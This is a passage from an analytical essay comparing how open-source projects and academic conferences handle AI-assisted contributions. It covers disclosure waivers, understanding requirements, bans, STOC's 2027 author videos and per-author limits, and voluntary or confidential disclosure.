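Milovidov (2026), who wrote ClickHouse's policy, gives the fullest account of working under a disclosure waiver in *Agentic coding at ClickHouse*. He recalls that a year earlier, bad code made him suspect that a contributor had used AI. Now typos in variable names and trivial memory mistakes make him suspect that the contributor forgot to use it. If he is right, an "AI used" label would mark the better contributions in his reviewers' queue.

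That is one person's impression, and he also describes a large influx of contributions of varying quality. His company has a commercial interest, since most of the hosted AI coding platforms he lists are its customers.

ClickHouse can also waive disclosure more safely than most projects because it runs between 20 and 80 million automated tests a day. Its review bot looks for race conditions and badly managed resources, so human reviewers mainly judge the architecture and whether the change makes sense. A volunteer project with a few hundred tests would lose the warning that disclosure gives reviewers and have nothing to replace it. Milovidov mentions that even at ClickHouse, code from agents gets more scrutiny. Colleagues can ask each other where code came from, but a reviewer of a stranger's pull request would have to guess.

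The *Guidelines for AI-assisted Contributions* for Apache Cloudberry, another database, require tests for AI-generated code and still ask contributors to tick a box if AI generated a significant part. The tests will probably catch more bugs than the box, but maintainers need the box to know when the testing rule applies. They wouldn't need it for that if they required tests for all code.

One template, AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), goes beyond a waiver and forbids disclosure. It promises contributors that nobody will ask what happens on their own machines. It also tells them to leave out notes about AI, on the grounds that "Disclosure does not make an unacceptable contribution acceptable", and warns that a submission with such a note may be closed automatically. A programmer could therefore lose a good patch by forgetting to switch off Claude Code's co-author line,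 even though the same patch would get a review with the line deleted. Maintainers can also close anything they believe an AI generated, without proof. Whether AI wrote the work still matters to them under this policy, but they no longer have the only honest source of information about it.

### Asking contributors to explain their work

Most projects with an AI policy require a person to take responsibility for the contribution, and some specify what that person must know. In the Red Hat guide *What should an AI policy actually govern?*, Brooks (2026) likewise prioritizes human accountability over bans on particular tools.

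Hora and Robbes quote several projects' rules on human involvement in AI-assisted work. The maintainers of uv, which installs Python packages, require "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI" and don't allow autonomous agents. Selenium, which automates web browsers, tells contributors to "read, review, and understand all AI-assisted output before requesting review". FastAPI, a toolkit for web services, asks for "meaningful human intervention, judgement, context", which is harder to check. Its maintainers may block the accounts of people who send low-effort AI work.

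Icechunk, a project for storing large scientific datasets, requires contributors to be able to explain why their changes are correct, whether they wrote the code by hand or had an AI generate all of it. Reviewers can enforce this rule without knowing whether a contributor used AI.

None of these projects sets an exam. The test is a conversation on the pull request. With the 300-line patch that retries failed connections, it might go like this:

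1. The maintainer picks a decision that the patch doesn't justify, such as the limit of five retries, and asks why the contributor chose it.
2. He asks about a case that the code doesn't mention. Suppose the server carried out the first request but its reply got lost.
3. He asks for a small change and looks at where she makes it.

A contributor who understands her patch can answer the second question in a sentence, by explaining that the retry would carry out the request twice, so the function is safe only for requests that do no harm when repeated. But someone who doesn't understand the patch can often get the same answer by pasting the question into a chatbot.

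In August 2026, five teams from the Rust programming language project adopted an LLM policy for its main repository. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, complains that people waste reviewers' time by copying text mechanically to and from an LLM. Before the policy, the project had needed dedicated channels and moderation rules for such cases. Nelson regrets that these measures work against the project's aim of being transparent and welcoming.

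Rules about understanding therefore tend to come with rules about who writes the replies. *Automated Code and AI*, the policy of the Python data tool Ibis, tells contributors not to paste LLM text into comments and descriptions. The maintainers of rust-analyzer, which helps editors make sense of Rust code, adapted uv's policy. They allow AI text in a comment only if the contributor puts it in a quote block, discloses that it is AI text, and adds their own explanation. They suggest that people who need a translation write in their native language and quote the AI's version underneath. Their policy thus requires disclosure in the discussion, where maintainers most need to know who is talking.

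The conversation also takes time. Suppose a full review takes 60 minutes and an opening question takes 10, and that a share *f* of contributors can't answer, so the maintainer closes their patches unread. Asking first then takes an average of 10 + 60(1 − *f*) minutes per patch, which saves time only if *f* is above one in six. The average is 40 minutes if half fail and 67 if one in twenty fails, in which case the maintainer questions 19 competent people for each one screened out. A question that a chatbot would struggle with takes longer to write, because the maintainer must first read some of the patch.

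Such a test probably works best on strangers, and a project can apply it only to them, as Ghostty's maintainers do with vouching. But the test can't detect copied code.

### Bans

According to RedMonk, quality and philosophical objections have increasingly motivated new bans since the early ones at Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU. Forgejo, which makes software for hosting code, and Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's computers, now have bans too.

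Copyright is the most common legal reason for excluding AI output. A preview version of the documentation for Twisted, a Python networking toolkit, excludes it because the law is undeveloped and "we cannot easily un-include" the code if the law changes. QEMU's maintainers reasoned similarly about the Developer Certificate of Origin. PowerDNS (2025), which makes software for looking up internet addresses, adds that nobody can tell which people deserve credit for an AI's output. Disclosure doesn't answer that objection, because "Assisted-by: LLM" credits a tool and none of the programmers whose code it was trained on.

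Twisted's maintainers also keep AI text out of discussions, because a person with an LLM can produce it faster than anyone else can read it. This problem exists even when the text is accurate, and labeling it wouldn't reduce the amount people have to read.

The ethical case came up in August 2026, when developers of the Linux distribution Debian voted on eight proposals about AI. *Optimistic take on AI* (Mahinovs, 2026) summarises the strictest, which would have amended Debian's Social Contract and so needed a two-thirds majority. Besides copyright and quality, the proposal's supporters cited harm to the community, the load that AI companies' scrapers put on websites, and the "staggering" resources that training consumes. They exempted software that Debian packages but doesn't write, such as the Linux kernel.

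Mahinovs calls that exemption inconsistent. He argues that if the copyright status of AI code is too uncertain to accept, Debian should also go back to a pre-AI version of the kernel. He is right about copyright, because Debian distributes the kernel's code too. The exemption is easier to defend on ethical grounds, since people can decline to do something themselves without shunning everyone who does it. His claim that the quality problems haven't existed for at least a year is hard to reconcile with kernel reviewers' experience in 2026.

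Defenders also value a clear norm. "No AI" is easier to remember than "disclose substantial use", and the maintainers of copyparty, a file server, advertise it as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software!" But bans have thresholds too. Hora and Robbes quote the policy of NewPipe, a video app, which generally prohibits generative AI for new features and larger changes, so contributors must decide which changes count as larger. They also quote the policy of Typst, a typesetting program, which refuses work "implemented by an AI model" but doesn't make clear whether a line completed by AI counts.

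*How to contribute*, a guide for one small project, does without a disclosure rule by refusing anything in which AI was "involved in any step". Read literally, that would exclude work by a programmer who learned something from the AI overview above her search results. The guide acknowledges that the system "works based on trust". Maintainers ask about AI if they see a need and otherwise rely on contributors not to lie.

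A ban depends on that trust as much as a disclosure rule does. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 contributions are made with AI, and 10 of those 40 contributors are honest about it. Those 10 would label their work under a disclosure rule and stay away under a ban. Either way, 30 of the other 90 contributions involve hidden AI use, so the reviewer knows no more about those 90 under a ban than under a disclosure rule. With a ban, she has 10 fewer patches to review, but the project loses whatever was good in them.

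This assumes that nobody changes how they work. A defender could fairly reply that some of the 40 would write their patches by hand if the project asked, and that people who dislike AI may join a project because of its ban.

Opinion on bans is moving in both directions. QEMU's developers are debating whether to relax theirs, while nyalldawson, in *Add QEP428*, proposed in autumn 2026 that the mapping program QGIS adopt a strict "NOT ALLOWED" policy. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has replaced its ban with a disclosure rule. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that authors may generate content with AI if they disclose it and take responsibility. The 2026 rules banned LLM-generated text but also required disclosure, because authors could use AI for help with grammar and fluency if they disclosed it.

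### Limits and videos at STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying several new rules for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to solve important open problems, or make progress on them, without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers fear a flood of such papers, followed by talks from speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

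| Rule | The committee's reason | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | Keeps the volume manageable | Puts no limit on the number of authors |
| Named authors | People should stand behind their work | Reviewers may favour famous names |
| Public submissions | Discourages rushed drafts and lets reviewers use LLMs without breaching confidentiality | Authors may hold back early results |
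| A video by an author | Shows that an author understands the paper | Nobody can ask a follow-up question |
| AI allowed for authors and reviewers | Helps with research, writing and checking | Reviewers may lean on it too heavily |

The video is the most original of these. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. Playing 1,665 of them once would take between 555 and 833 hours, or about six to eight hours each if split among the 99 committee members.

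Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits, even though the committee says it is still judging the paper and not the video. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), likes the added friction but worries that the videos will hurt non-native English speakers. He also thinks the five-paper limit could hurt students with prolific advisers.

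STOC has also kept disclosure. Its call for papers requires authors to disclose substantive AI use but exempts minor copy-editing. In its explanation, the committee also suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if it says that the authors used no AI. Reviewers must describe their own use too. If the 2027 meeting goes well, it will be hard to tell how much the disclosures contributed.

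On 3 November 2026, the day after the deadline, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous editions. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without limits. Despite its restrictions, STOC grew faster than two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, which had recently grown by 50% and 66%.

It is too early to conclude that the rules failed. The list predates the video deadline of 16 November, and STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Nobody knows how many papers people would have sent without the rules, and AI had improved since the earlier conferences closed. Reducing volume was only one of the rules' aims. The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, and the speakers won't face questions until June.

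The count does show a weakness in the limit, since 333 people working alone could have submitted the entire list at five papers each. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, allows 25 papers per author but has added a limit aimed at newcomers for 2027. Under this limit, an author can appear on at most one paper that has no eligible reviewer among its authors, and an eligible reviewer must already have a paper at a recognised venue. This ties the number of submissions to the supply of reviewers, but it disadvantages talented outsiders.

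Theorists haven't settled on a model. The organisers of FOCS, STOC's sister conference, are collecting opinions on possible changes until 4 January 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026, *FOCS community survey*). Some theory faculty propose similar ideas for hiring. In a statement quoted in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), they suggest that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test understanding more thoroughly, for instance with a blackboard talk. A live talk is a better test than a recording because the audience can interrupt, but no conference could hold 1,665 of them before making its decisions.

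### Voluntary and confidential disclosure

Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, understood that what authors disclosed under STOC's rule would not count against their paper. That gives them no reason to lie, but he asked what a reviewer should then do with the information, which journals also have to decide. One commenter guessed that the committee was collecting data for a future policy. Another admitted to mostly skipping papers whose authors say they verified the proofs and take full responsibility, because so many are terrible to read. Disclosure can therefore put readers off even if the committee doesn't penalise it.

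One response is to make disclosure voluntary. Avi Staiman notes in The Scholarly Kitchen that some people favour this because publishers can't enforce a duty to disclose. Under a voluntary rule, an author who says nothing has broken no promise, and honest authors no longer carry a burden that others avoid. The statements journals do receive may be more informative, since they come from people who want to explain something. Journals might not lose many declarations, because few authors comply with compulsory rules.

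If disclosure were voluntary, publishers could no longer act on a missing disclosure, as IOP Publishing did when it retracted the *Physica Scripta* article. Authors with the most to hide would also be the least likely to disclose it. A voluntary rule is more reasonable when AI polishes prose than when it analyzes data.

Under confidential disclosure, authors must still report their use of AI, but only to the editor, who doesn't pass the statement on to reviewers or readers. The gap at *JAMA Network Open* suggested that some authors will tell an editor things they won't tell the public. The editor could ask a statistician to check an AI-run analysis, and an author who had used AI for translation wouldn't have to disclose it publicly.

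The drawbacks are that editors have prejudices too and readers never learn how the work was made. Someone trying to reproduce an analysis needs to know that a model chose the method.

Withholding the statement only until the journal accepts the paper would still leave the author's reputation at risk. Fortnow expects that once departments use disclosures to judge theorists, people will write them carefully, "maybe in a misleading way or worse". A journal could measure how much secrecy affects what authors declare by promising it to a random half of them and comparing the two groups.

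### The alternatives compared

The table shows what each alternative does, on its own, for the four purposes of disclosure.

| Approach | Helps reviewers | Establishes responsibility | Makes problems traceable | Informs readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | No; tests must do the work | Yes, if the rule says so | No | No |
| Understanding requirement | Yes, but questions take time | Yes, and tests whether the contributor can answer for the work | No | No |
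| Ban | Only if contributors obey | Contributors remain responsible | Less AI code to trace, if they obey | Only if contributors obey |
| Limit per author | Fewer papers from prolific authors | No | No | No |
| Author video | Yes, if they watch it | Tests one author | No | No |
| Voluntary disclosure | When the contributor chooses | Adds little | Rarely | When the contributor chooses |
| Confidential disclosure | Only if the editor acts on it | Gives the editor a statement to hold authors to | Only through the journal's records | No |
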